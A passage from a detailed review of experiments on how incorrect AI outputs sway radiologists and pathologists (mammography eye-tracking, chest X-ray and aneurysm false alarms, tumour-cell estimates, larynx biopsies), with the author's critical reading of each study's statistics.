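The mix of cases also matters. If the missed cancers carried no marks, 20 of the 60 mammograms were unmarked, and 14 of those 20 women had cancer. An unmarked mammogram was therefore no reason for reassurance in this set, though it would be a fairly good one in routine screening. The readers behaved as if they were in routine screening. The experiment is thus a fair test of how they respond to unmarked mammograms, but it doesn't measure how often such mammograms mislead them at work. According to Hall, the researchers named the small number of correctly unmarked cases,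 the use of a single company's software and the readers' limited experience with AI as weaknesses. With more experience, readers might learn what the software tends to miss, or they might come to trust it more.

### What the eye tracker recorded

An eye tracker records fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it (P = .03). On the false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 seconds without it (P < .01).

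Published accounts differ on which cases had the shorter fixations. AuntMinnie reports that they were on the missed cancers, as does Pesapane, who led the experiment with shifted BI-RADS categories, in the opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* But according to Taib and colleagues' own abstract, they were on the false alarms, and Hall quotes the journal paper as describing "a quicker, more superficial review of FP prompts" (FP means false positive). (Hall also mistakenly gives the durations as 54 and 56 seconds instead of hundredths of a second.) Placing the shorter fixations on the missed cancers makes the evidence for reduced search look stronger than it is, because readers then seem to have looked both less often and more briefly at the cancers they missed.

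Even in the correct version, the fixation rate on missed cancers fell by only about 6%, or from roughly 12 fixations to 11 over a 25-second reading, while the number of cancers found fell by almost half. The rates are also oddly low, at about one fixation every two seconds, when people looking at a picture usually make about three a second. The researchers presumably counted only some fixations. AuntMinnie describes the cameras as recording sustained gaze over specific areas of the image, so the figures may not measure how much of the breast the readers searched.

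The P values are also less reassuring than they look. AuntMinnie gives P = .001 for the shorter fixations, but a signed-rank test on ten readers can't go below .002. The researchers must have compared something more numerous than readers, probably individual readings. Readings by the same ten people are not independent of one another, and treating them as if they were can make a tiny difference look more certain than it is.

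In the passage that Hall quotes, the researchers write that readers searched less and paused less often, "leading to undetected lesions". This is plausible, but a 6% fall in a rough measure of gaze isn't enough to show it. An average over the whole reading would barely change whether a reader missed the cancer by skipping a single crucial glance or looked at it and decided it was nothing. To tell these apart, researchers need to know, for each missed cancer, whether the reader's eyes ever rested on it and for how long. Researchers who study missed lesions call it a search error when the reader never looked at the lesion, a recognition error when she looked only briefly, and a decision error when she looked for long enough but still dismissed it.

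The researchers' claim that search changed only with wrong suggestions is also puzzling. When a reader opens a case, the absence of marks looks the same whether the software has missed a cancer or the breast is healthy. If that absence made readers search less, it should have done so in both situations. The set included only six healthy women whom the software left unmarked, too few to show an effect of this size, so the apparent difference may only reflect the number of cases.

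### When looking less helps

A larger eye-tracking study, with more typical AI output, found that radiologists looked at less of the breast and performed better with AI. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 screening radiologists from 10 institutions, with a median of 12 years' experience. They read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without an AI system that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. The researchers didn't select the cases for the AI's mistakes.

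The main measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI. The AUC is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy case. Misses fell from 165 to 115 in 900 readings of cancers, and false recalls fell from 99 to 80 in 900 readings of healthy women. Neither drop was statistically significant (P = .06 for misses and .46 for false recalls), so the AUC is the firmer result. Average reading time was about 30 seconds with or without AI.

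| | Without AI | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of breast area near a fixation | 11.1% | 9.5% | .004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | .006 |
| Time until first looking at the lesion | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | .13 |

The researchers counted tissue as covered if it lay within 2.5 degrees of a fixation, which measures search more directly than the number of fixations per second. Coverage fell by about a seventh. Even before the drop, readers looked directly at only a ninth of the breast and presumably used peripheral vision for the rest.

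The readers' eyes reached the cancers in three to four seconds with or without the AI, but with it they stayed there a second longer. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from how the readers judged what they had already seen, rather than from finding something new. If correct marks help partly by changing readers' judgement, missing marks probably do harm in the same way, which would explain how the Nottingham readers could miss so many cancers with so little change in their gaze.

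RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release about the study, quotes Gommers as suggesting that a low score reassured radiologists and let them move more quickly through clearly normal cases. It includes the mammogram of a healthy 52-year-old woman. Seven of the 12 radiologists recalled her when they read without AI, but the software rated her as low risk. Radiologists reassured by that rating would have spared her an unnecessary recall, but if she had had cancer and received the same rating, they would have missed it.

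Gommers acknowledged that relying too much on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers, but argued that the risk is fairly low because AI can perform as well as radiologists. Similar accuracy isn't enough to show that the risk is low. AI that finds as many cancers as a radiologist still misses some, and leaving those unmarked does harm only if the radiologist would have found them unaided. In the Nottingham set, unaided readers found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, so relying on it could have made them miss many cancers they would otherwise have found. But the researchers chose that set, and a random sample of the AI's misses might include more cancers that nobody would have seen.

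A comparison of double readings suggests that radiologists leave some of an AI's misses uncorrected. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either an AI or a radiologist read each case first, and a second reader then made the final decision. As first readers, the AI found 83.6% of the cancers and the radiologists found 84.3%. The second reading raised sensitivity to 85.2% when the AI had gone first and to 90.7% when a radiologist had. Second readers may have trusted the AI's negative results too much, or the AI's misses may have been harder to spot than a colleague's. Much of the difference could also be due to chance, since the AI's sensitivity had a 95% interval of 76.1% to 91.2%.

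Marks on an image don't necessarily narrow a reader's search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small pilot study with chest X-rays, radiologists found the lesion sooner when the software drew a box around it from the start. But they also spent longer on the image, and their gaze changed in a different way from that of Gommers and colleagues' readers. The study is limited by its size and didn't use mammograms, but it gives a reason not to assume that every display makes readers look at less of the image. For now, the laboratory evidence on non-specialists is more consistent about the outcome. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that, in experiments by Kunar and colleagues, inaccurate marks led people to miss more cancers.

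### Marking more of the image

Taib and colleagues recommend that companies choose algorithms and thresholds that leave fewer cancers unmarked, because readers seem able to dismiss false marks. They also say this shouldn't increase the number of marks. According to AuntMinnie, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, although images with many marks are probably also harder to read.

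Lowering the threshold, for example from 10 to 5, would make the software mark some of the cancers it now misses, but also more healthy tissue. Only a better algorithm could reduce both missed cancers and false marks. The case for a lower threshold also depends on false marks being harmless, but the Nottingham readers had already recalled most of the healthy women in question before they saw any marks. A false mark could do more harm on a breast that the reader would otherwise have passed as normal.

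If the software missed fewer cancers, radiologists would also have more reason to trust a mammogram with no marks. If it left only one cancer in 50 unmarked, a radiologist might be even less likely to find that one herself. The improvement would probably still be worthwhile, because far fewer cancers would go unmarked. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that a new version of the AI or an update to the mammography machine could cause the software to miss more cancers, and that even experienced radiologists who have grown used to good performance might not notice.

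## False alarms and false all-clears on chest X-rays and brain scans

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists reading chest X-rays asked for far more unnecessary scans after a false alarm than when they read alone. The Nottingham readers, by contrast, recalled fewer healthy women after the software had wrongly marked their mammograms. Bernstein and colleagues invented the AI's results, as Dratsch and colleagues did, but they also had the same radiologists read every image without AI results.

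### Ninety chest X-rays, read four times

Six radiologists at a single site, with between one and 14 years' experience, read the same 90 X-rays in four sessions. The sessions were at least a month apart, and nearly four months apart on average. Half the X-rays came from patients with biopsy-confirmed lung cancer, and half from patients whose CT scan had shown no lump. For each X-ray, the radiologist decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT, which shows the chest in slices and can usually show whether a shadow is a tumour.

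The first session had no AI. In each of the other three, the researchers told the radiologists they were using a different AI program with an AUC above 0.85. None of the programs existed. Atalay, a chest radiologist, had chosen the result shown for every X-ray. The word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and an experimenter on a video call read it aloud. Of the 90 results, 78 were right, eight were false alarms and four were false all-clears. The same 12 were wrong in all three AI sessions.

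| Session | Cancers missed on the 4 false all-clears | Unneeded CTs on the 8 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) |
| Result kept in the patient's record | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) |
| Result deleted | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) |
| Result kept, suspicious region outlined | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

Compared with unaided reading, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points when the AI gave a false all-clear and by 29 to 35 points when it gave a false alarm.

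These percentages come from few readings. The researchers left out one radiologist who had partly guessed the purpose of the experiment, so each figure for missed cancers comes from five people reading four X-rays each, or 20 readings. Each figure for false alarms comes from 40. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, so a rate can be 2.7%, which is about half a reading out of 20. The radiologists missed roughly one cancer at most in 20 readings when they worked alone, and between four and seven with AI. They ordered about 21 unneeded CTs in 40 readings alone, and 32 to 34 with AI.

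Unaided reading always came first, as it did in the Swedish and Nottingham studies, but here a general change in the readers' habits over time can't explain the results. Missed cancers and unneeded follow-up CTs both increased, each in the direction of the wrong label. Radiologists who had become more willing to order CTs would have missed fewer cancers, and those who had become less willing would have ordered fewer unneeded scans. The same readers were also more accurate than when unaided on the X-rays with correct AI results, in all three AI sessions. It is hard to think of an explanation for all of this other than the labels.

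Bernstein and colleagues believe that the harm in clinics is probably larger than what they measured, partly because they put the wrong results on X-rays that radiologists were likely to read correctly, where wrong advice should have less influence. But this choice of X-rays doesn't necessarily mean that they underestimated the harm. Although wrong advice is less likely to make a radiologist dismiss an obvious cancer, it can only make her miss cancers that she would have found alone, and these radiologists would have found nearly all of them. Many of the cancers that software in clinics misses are ones that radiologists would miss without it, so its failure to flag those doesn't lower their accuracy.

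Studies that include only correct AI suggestions can't detect the loss of accuracy that wrong ones cause. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency physicians ordered a CT in about two thirds of the subtle cases of collapsed lung that they had missed before a correct alert. The researchers used only X-rays on which the software was right, and they acknowledge that they can't assess automation bias from their results.

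### Keeping, deleting or outlining the result

Two of the AI sessions differed only in whether the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would be kept in the patient's file or deleted. The reasoning is that a radiologist who overrules a result on file leaves evidence against herself if the AI turns out to be right. Some radiologists had the "kept" session first and others the "deleted" session.

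Deleting the result lowered the rate of unneeded CTs from 86.0% to 80.5% (P = .03), or about two readings in 40. It also lowered the rate of missed cancers from 33.0% to 26.7%, or about one reading in 20, but that difference was not significant (P = .13). The effect is small, but the radiologists knew that they were in an experiment and that nobody would sue them. A result on file might influence radiologists more in a hospital. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the same laboratory's later research on how people judge radiologists who contradict AI.

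In the last session the result stayed on file, and the software also seemed to draw a box around the suspicious region of every X-ray it called abnormal. Missed cancers on the false all-clears fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (P = .04), even though X-rays labeled "Normal" had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes made the abnormal X-rays less tiring to search and left the readers more attention for the rest. But this session always came last, like the one with Pesapane and colleagues' heatmaps, so practice or growing doubt about AI could also explain the improvement.

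On the false alarms themselves, where a box might have let a reader check the spot and dismiss it, the rate of unneeded CTs fell only from 86.0% to 80.5% (P = .19). That is still 29 points worse than reading alone. (The abstract gives P < .05 for every comparison with unaided reading, but for this one the paper reports .052.)

### Real false alarms on brain scans

Errors invented for a study could be more or less persuasive than the ones software makes. The false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* came from mdbrain, a commercial product in routine use at a radiology practice in Munich. Nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without mdbrain's marks. Ten scans contained at least one false alarm, and the other ten contained only correct marks. Half of the false alarms marked harmless vessel loops.

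The nine readers were three residents with 6 to 12 months of neuroradiology, three qualified radiologists and three qualified neuroradiologists. Each reader had two sessions at least four weeks apart, and in each session had the software for one half of the scans and not for the other. Order therefore can't explain the results, though it might explain those with the boxes on the X-rays. But the researchers encouraged trust in the software by first showing the readers five scans on which it had been right and telling them to look at its marks before the original images.

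The readers rated each stretch of artery as "certainly", "likely", "likely not" or "certainly not" an aneurysm. They also recommended no follow-up, another MRI scan, or a catheter angiogram, which carries some risk. The table shows the results where there were false alarms, and the sensitivity and specificity over all 20 scans.

| Readers | "Certainly no aneurysm" at a false alarm, alone → with AI | Follow-up recommended at a false alarm | Sensitivity per aneurysm | Specificity per patient |
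|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 → 7 of 30 | 10 → 22 of 30 | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.66 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 → 14 of 30 | 11 → 12 of 30 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Very experienced | 19 → 19 of 30 | 11 → 9 of 30 | 0.94 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.94 |
| All | 56 → 40 of 90 | 32 → 43 of 90 | 0.88 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.79 |

Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose and specificity didn't change, because a 15-point fall in the residents' specificity cancelled rises of 9 and 6 points in the other two groups. None of these three changes was statistically significant, and with only three readers in each group, they were unlikely to be. There is stronger evidence that the residents became less certain (P = .002 for the change in their ratings).

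Specificity also understates how false alarms affected the residents. The researchers counted a reader as wrong only if she rated an aneurysm "likely" or "certainly" present. A resident who moved from "certainly not" to "likely not" was still counted as correct, but her patient might have another scan. With AI, the residents gave 12 fewer "certainly not" ratings and recommended 12 more follow-up scans, all MRIs, so in effect they recommended a scan whenever they weren't certain.

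The same residents missed about three in ten aneurysms when they worked alone and none when they had the software. Whether that is worth the extra scans depends on how common aneurysms are, and about 2% of people have one. The researchers work through an example with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. Among 1,000 people, the software would mark about 18 of the 20 with an aneurysm and 162 of those without one, so about one in ten marked scans would show a real aneurysm. (The paper gives one in nine, apparently because the researchers divided the true alarms by the false alarms instead of by all alarms.) With AI, the three residents asked for another MRI for 21 of the 30 false alarms, compared with 9 of 30 when they read alone. If residents in practice changed by the same amount, the 162 false alarms would lead to about 65 extra scans.

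Two senior neuroradiologists decided which marks were false. They relied mostly on the same scans that the readers saw, because only one patient had a catheter angiogram. They agreed with each other completely, and the most senior of the nine readers, working without AI, agreed with them on every case, so the labels are probably right.

The experiment included no aneurysms that the software had missed, so it didn't measure whether false all-clears do harm. They may do so here too, as they seem to have done in Nottingham, because many of the readers assumed that the company had tuned its product to miss very little and weren't much concerned about missed aneurysms.

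### The same advice under two names

None of these experiments can show whether readers follow the advice because it comes from a machine. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) varied the supposed source. In an online experiment, 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine doctors diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays and a short history. Each case came with written findings and a diagnosis, which were right for six cases and wrong for two, chosen at random. Some participants read that the advice came from "CHEST-AI", and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both descriptions claimed expert-level performance. Human experts had actually prepared all of the advice.

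The stated source of the advice made no significant difference to radiologists' accuracy. They rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from AI, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong. This suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias on chest X-rays is closer to anchoring, in which any advice sways people who see it before forming their own view.

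Evidence from breast screening points the other way. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reader was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI. But the AI and the radiologists made their own mistakes, and the AI's may have been easier to spot. Gaube and colleagues kept the mistakes identical, so their study is a cleaner test of whether labelling advice as AI or human matters.

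Radiologists scored about 40 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other doctors about 38 points lower. The study had no unaided group, so these gaps don't show how much wrong advice lowered accuracy compared with working alone. Participants who rejected a wrong diagnosis also counted as correct whatever diagnosis they gave instead, so "accuracy" under wrong advice measures only how often they rejected it. Radiologists did so about half the time and the other doctors 38% of the time, calculated from the numbers who rejected both wrong diagnoses, one or neither.

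Gaube and colleagues also report that 27.5% of radiologists accepted both pieces of wrong advice and 28.3% rejected both, and they conclude that some doctors are consistently susceptible. Two cases per radiologist are too few to support this. If every radiologist had tossed a coin to decide whether to accept each wrong diagnosis, a quarter would have accepted both and a quarter would have rejected both, which is close to the observed shares. The researchers also found that neither years of practice nor attitudes to AI predicted who was susceptible, as one would expect if the differences were mostly due to chance.

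The particular X-ray being read had a clearer effect. Wrong advice lowered accuracy a lot on two cases with disease in places that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs. To find it, readers had to check areas that the advice gave them no reason to check.

### A better AI and a worse one

Ideally, readers would follow a good AI often and a poor one rarely. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, tested whether they do, using 120 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer. Thirty readers (20 chest radiologists and 10 residents) first read the X-rays alone. The researchers then split them into two groups of equal skill to read the X-rays again, one with an AI trained on a full set of images and the other with an AI trained on a tenth of that set. The readers didn't know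 there were two AIs.

The two AIs differed most in accuracy on X-rays of medium difficulty, where the better one was 85% accurate and the worse one 45%, according to RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023). Both were nearly perfect on easy X-rays, and on the hardest they were 39% and 28% accurate.

With the better AI, readers' AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.82. They found 63% of the cancers, up from 53%, and their specificity rose from 0.88 to 0.94. With the worse AI, the AUC stayed at 0.75.

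Readers followed the worse AI almost as often as the better one. Lee and colleagues found that readers changed their original reading to match the AI in 224 of 334 cases (67%) with the better AI and in 229 of 386 (59%) with the worse one. The denominators are presumably the readings in which the AI contradicted the reader. With the worse AI, the good changes and the bad ones must have roughly cancelled out, since the readers' average AUC stayed flat.

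RSNA shows one change for the worse. A chest radiologist with 17 years' experience had correctly marked a three-centimetre cancer in the upper part of the right lung. The worse AI rated the X-ray as normal, and in the second session the radiologist did too. The 59% also includes changes for the better, so the number of other changes for the worse and the accuracy lost to wrong outputs are unclear. The better AI surely caused some changes for the worse too, since it was wrong on most of the hardest X-rays, but its correct suggestions more than made up for them.

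### Why false alarms misled these readers

The Nottingham mammography readers already recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women unaided, so they had little room to get worse. The radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment ordered a CT for about four of the eight healthy patients when they read alone, and the Munich residents wanted follow-up for a third of the harmless vessels. False alarms could cause many more additional errors in those two groups. This explains why the Nottingham readers didn't get worse, but not why they got better, so something else must also differ.

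Experience is one possible explanation. The Nottingham readers were specialists with a median of 14 years' practice, and the Munich neuroradiologists, also specialists, lost no certainty when the AI raised false alarms. However, Morton's *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* (2023) reports that in Lee and colleagues' experiment, neither expertise nor attitudes to AI significantly affected how well readers did with the software. A later Korean experiment gave readers of chest images either a more accurate or a less accurate language model. Its researchers thought that expertise "may serve as a safeguard", according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

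The form of the alarm probably also matters. On the chest X-rays, readers got one word for the whole image, so to reject "Abnormal", a radiologist had to be satisfied that nothing anywhere in it was suspicious. The mammography software marked a specific place and gave it a score. A low score may reassure a reader, as it perhaps did on one normal mammogram in the Nottingham set.

Marking the location of a suspected finding doesn't seem to be enough to help readers dismiss false alarms. With boxes on the chest X-rays, the rate of unneeded CTs was still far higher than without AI, and the Munich software also marked the exact vessel. The score may be what lets readers dismiss a mark, but this is a guess, since none of these researchers showed readers the same false alarms with and without scores.

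Readers also face different consequences for dismissing an alarm. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* describes false alarms on chest X-rays that came from the shadows of nipples, shoulder blades and blood vessels seen end-on. An X-ray flattens the whole chest into one picture, so a radiologist often can't prove from it that a shadow is harmless. Ordering a CT takes her little effort. If she dismisses the alarm and is wrong, she has missed a cancer that the software found, and there may be a record of it.

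Two of the Munich readers said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked vessel for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Another said that a positive AI result unsettles the doctors who order the scans, and the radiologist then has to justify disagreeing with it. Breast screening readers also fear missing a cancer, but dismissing a mark is more routine for them because they clear nearly every woman, and in many programmes a second reader looks at the same mammogram.

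False alarms seem to do less harm when the image clearly shows whether the AI is right. Fresh bleeding in the brain, for example, usually shows up clearly on a CT scan. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which covered 3,902 emergency head scans, describes the products' false alarms as "often easily dismissible by human readers". In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, the software wrongly flagged 12.65% of the scans without bleeding. The radiologists wrongly flagged 0.17%, so they evidently didn't follow most of the false alarms.

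Dismissing false alarms still took time. One study in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found that radiologists spent a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer on wrongly flagged head scans. The study used the radiologists' own reports as the reference diagnosis, and two senior radiologists checked the AI's results. If a false alarm convinced the radiologist and the two checkers missed it, it would have counted as a correct detection. The study was therefore better suited to timing the false alarms that radiologists rejected than to finding the ones they believed.

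## Wrong suggestions in pathology

Unlike a chest X-ray, a digital pathology slide doesn't fit on one screen. Slide images often measure more than 100,000 pixels in each direction, according to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). At full detail, an image that size would fill about 5,000 ordinary screens. Pathologists therefore scan a slide at low magnification and zoom in on the parts that look important, so a suggestion about where to look can affect which parts they see in detail.

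Software can't process the image of a whole slide at once, so it cuts the image into small tiles, analyses each one and combines the results into an answer for the slide. It may misread a tile, for example by mistaking inflamed cells for tumour cells, or give too little weight to the few tiles that contain cancer. The pathologist sees only the final result, which may be a class (such as a tumour type or grade), a percentage or a highlighted area.

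Some suggestions are easier to check than others. A pathologist can zoom in on a highlighted area to check it, but she has to search the rest of the slide for anything the software missed. To check a percentage of tumour cells properly, she would have to count them, which takes too long in routine work. A wrong grade, like a wrong BI-RADS category, is hard to spot because there is no sharp boundary between neighbouring grades.

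*Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020) evaluates a tool that gathers and highlights evidence for grading tumours. Pathologists gave the correct grade in 17 of 20 cases with the tool and in 7 of 12 without it. All three errors with the tool were grades that were too low. The researchers attribute these errors to over-reliance, because the pathologists focused mostly on the evidence that the tool reported and missed features that it had failed to detect. That may well be right, but pathologists without the tool gave too low a grade in a larger share of cases (4 of 12), so the errors are not evidence that the tool made pathologists less accurate.

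### Estimating the share of tumour cells

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If there are too few, the test may miss a mutation. Direct DNA sequencing needs about 25% tumour cells, so an estimate that wrongly puts a sample above that threshold can lead to a false negative result and the wrong treatment. Pathologists disagree considerably on these estimates, partly because they have to judge the number of cells, not the area they cover, and tumour cells are often much larger than the cells around them.

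In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people who work with tissue samples to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. Twenty-five were pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. They first worked alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. These images blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

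The AI was a working system that the researchers had trained on one collection of breast cancer images. They applied it to images from that collection and two others, which included images of bowel cancer. It was very accurate on about half of the 20 images and made errors in both directions on the rest.

With the AI, the readers' average distance from the correct percentage fell from about 14 points to 12. But in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the reader switched to the AI's side of the 25% line, which decides whether the laboratory can rely on the test. The switch corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, so following the AI did slightly more harm than good on that question. The average can improve while these decisions get worse because correcting an estimate from 90% to 70% changes no decision, while a small error near 25% can.

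### What a 7% rate leaves out

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 changes by all 560 assisted estimates and report an automation bias rate of 7%. Most of those estimates can't have gone wrong in this way, because the AI was on the correct side of the line or the reader was already on the wrong one. If the AI was on the wrong side for at most the ten images where it was inaccurate, readers saw at most 280 wrong outputs, and the 38 changes were at least 14% of those. If it was on the wrong side for only five images, the rate was 27%. The researchers note that 7% agrees with the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues found in other medical fields, but such rates are comparable only if the systems were wrong about equally often.

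However, some of the 38 changes probably had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 24% one day may estimate 27% two weeks later, and the readers never did a second round without the AI. The researchers describe their count as automation bias in its "purest" form, but it also includes this ordinary inconsistency. A partial check would be to count how many right answers turned wrong when the AI's estimate was on the correct side of the cutoff.

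The countdown made no difference to the number of harmful changes, with 19 in 280 estimates both with and without it. The wrong answers were further from the truth under time pressure, by 28 points on average compared with 19, and the researchers conclude that hurry makes automation bias more severe. With only 19 answers in each group and a wide spread in both, a gap of that size could easily be chance. (Treating the answers as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 6 points.)

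Better evidence comes from how far readers moved toward the AI's figure. The researchers divided the distance between a reader's first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from her final estimate to the AI's figure. A score of 0 means that she kept her first estimate, and 1 means that she adopted the AI's figure. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. But the measure ignores direction. A reader who first says 30%, sees an AI figure of 50% and then says 20% has moved away from the AI and still scores 0.25. If time pressure makes estimates more erratic, the score will rise even if readers aren't following the AI more closely.

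Aubreville's later analysis of the same experiment uses the weighted-average model of anchoring, which does take account of direction. Readers gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, so the two methods agree. This isn't conclusive either, because a hurried first estimate reflects the reader's own judgment less accurately, which would also shift weight toward the AI. A countdown for each image also puts a different kind of pressure on readers than a pile of specimens waiting at the end of the day.

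### Telling good advice from bad

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, readers gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They apparently had some sense of when the AI was wrong, but they still moved toward its figure.

A weight of 0.30 on the AI's estimate is enough to change decisions. Suppose a sample contains 15% tumour cells, a pathologist estimates 20% on her own, and the AI shows 50%. The fitted equation for poor advice gives a final estimate of 0.64 × 20 + 0.30 × 50 + 2.2, or 30%. She has moved only a third of the way towards the AI's estimate, but she is now on the wrong side of the 25% threshold.

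The gap between 0.74 and 0.30 probably makes readers look more discerning than they were. When a pathologist's first estimate happened to be far off, the AI's figure was more likely to count as the better one. She would probably have moved closer to the truth, and so to the AI's figure, on a second look without AI. When her first estimate happened to be very good, the AI's figure would count as the worse one, and she would have had little reason to move. A second unaided round would have shown how much of the gap came from chance errors in the first estimates.

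More experienced readers relied on the AI somewhat less. On a four-step scale of experience, the reliance score fell by 0.06 with each step up. Only two of the 28 readers were on the lowest step, with less than five years' experience, so the experiment provides little evidence about beginners.

### When the AI repeats the reader's mistake

A wrong suggestion can also match a mistake that the pathologist has already made. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) call this false confirmation, and looked for it in a second analysis of the same readings, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. They compared 78 estimates where the AI was within 15 points of the reader's mistaken first estimate, and wrong in the same direction, with 139 where the AI was further away. When the AI was close, the weight on its figure was 0.60 and the weight on the reader's own was 0.25, compared with 0.43 and 0.47 when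 it was further away. The researchers conclude that pathologists show confirmation bias, favouring advice that agrees with them.

The way the estimates were selected could have produced much of this difference. The analysis included only final answers more than five points from the truth. A reader who had been 30 points off and then adopted a correct figure from the AI would have been excluded. This left the second group with readers who hadn't taken good advice, so the weight they gave the AI was bound to look low. In the first group, the reader's figure and the AI's were so close that a model can hardly separate their effects on the final answer.

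Readers were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their own, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24 when it was not. This extra confidence would matter if it stopped an unsure pathologist from asking a colleague. But the AI and the reader are probably closer on images that look straightforward, where readers would feel confident anyway, so their confidence should be compared with their unaided confidence on the same images.

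False confirmation, whatever its size, can't show up as a loss of accuracy against unaided reading, because the reader was already wrong before the AI gave its figure. But it does inflate any count of readers who ended up sharing the AI's mistake.

### Missed cancers of the larynx

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) reported few harmful cases, but they were serious. Eight pathologists from different French hospitals, ranging from newly qualified to specialists in head and neck disease, each read 115 slides of larynx biopsies. They classified each slide as normal tissue, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia is abnormal growth that can lead to cancer. Two other experts set the reference diagnoses. Each pathologist read every slide both with and without AI, at least two weeks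 apart and in random order.

Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues followed the design of earlier crossover experiments in pathology, including one that Kiani and colleagues published in 2020 on how a deep-learning assistant affected pathologists' classification of liver cancer.

The larynx software showed its predicted class, a confidence score marked as high or low, and an optional heatmap. The researchers planted none of its mistakes. With the software, the pathologists' sensitivity for carcinoma rose from 82.7% to 88.8%. In 312 readings of 39 carcinomas, the number missed fell from about 54 to about 35.

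The software itself missed six of the 39 carcinomas. Some had crushed tissue or had been cut at an awkward angle, and in one the cancer lay under a normal-looking surface. In 19 of the 48 assisted readings of these slides, the pathologist missed the carcinoma too. For apparently five of the 19, the same pathologist had found it when reading alone. The other 14 had missed it both times. So although 40% of these readings were wrong with the AI, the count of right answers that turned wrong was about 10%. (The paper's figures for missed carcinomas don't quite add up, because the 19 and the 15 that the software had correctly identified make 34, not 35.)

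The software's false alarms did not appear to lower the pathologists' accuracy. The researchers write that it mistook three high-grade dysplasias for carcinoma and that the pathologists corrected all three. The paper's accuracy figures for the software imply six such mistakes, but the pathologists' specificity for carcinoma was still slightly higher with the AI (94.7%) than without it (94.1%).

The researchers report that pathologists' responses to the missed carcinomas differed by seniority. One head and neck specialist accepted a wrong prediction of high-grade dysplasia, a less dangerous error than a diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. Another specialist rejected a prediction of low-grade dysplasia and chose high-grade, which was closer but still wrong. A newly qualified pathologist and a non-specialist in community practice followed predictions that were much further off.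 The researchers conclude that less experienced pathologists ignored the confidence score, which was low for all six slides.

That conclusion depends on four pathologists and a handful of readings. The comparison also covers only cases that had already gone wrong, so the specialists may have done no better than their colleagues on other slides. The non-specialist may have done worse because of unfamiliarity with the larynx, not too few years in the job. Across all slides with a low confidence score, the pathologists agreed with the reference diagnosis about as well with the AI as without it, so the AI's help roughly offset any harm on those slides.

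### Agreement with a wrong output and harm from it

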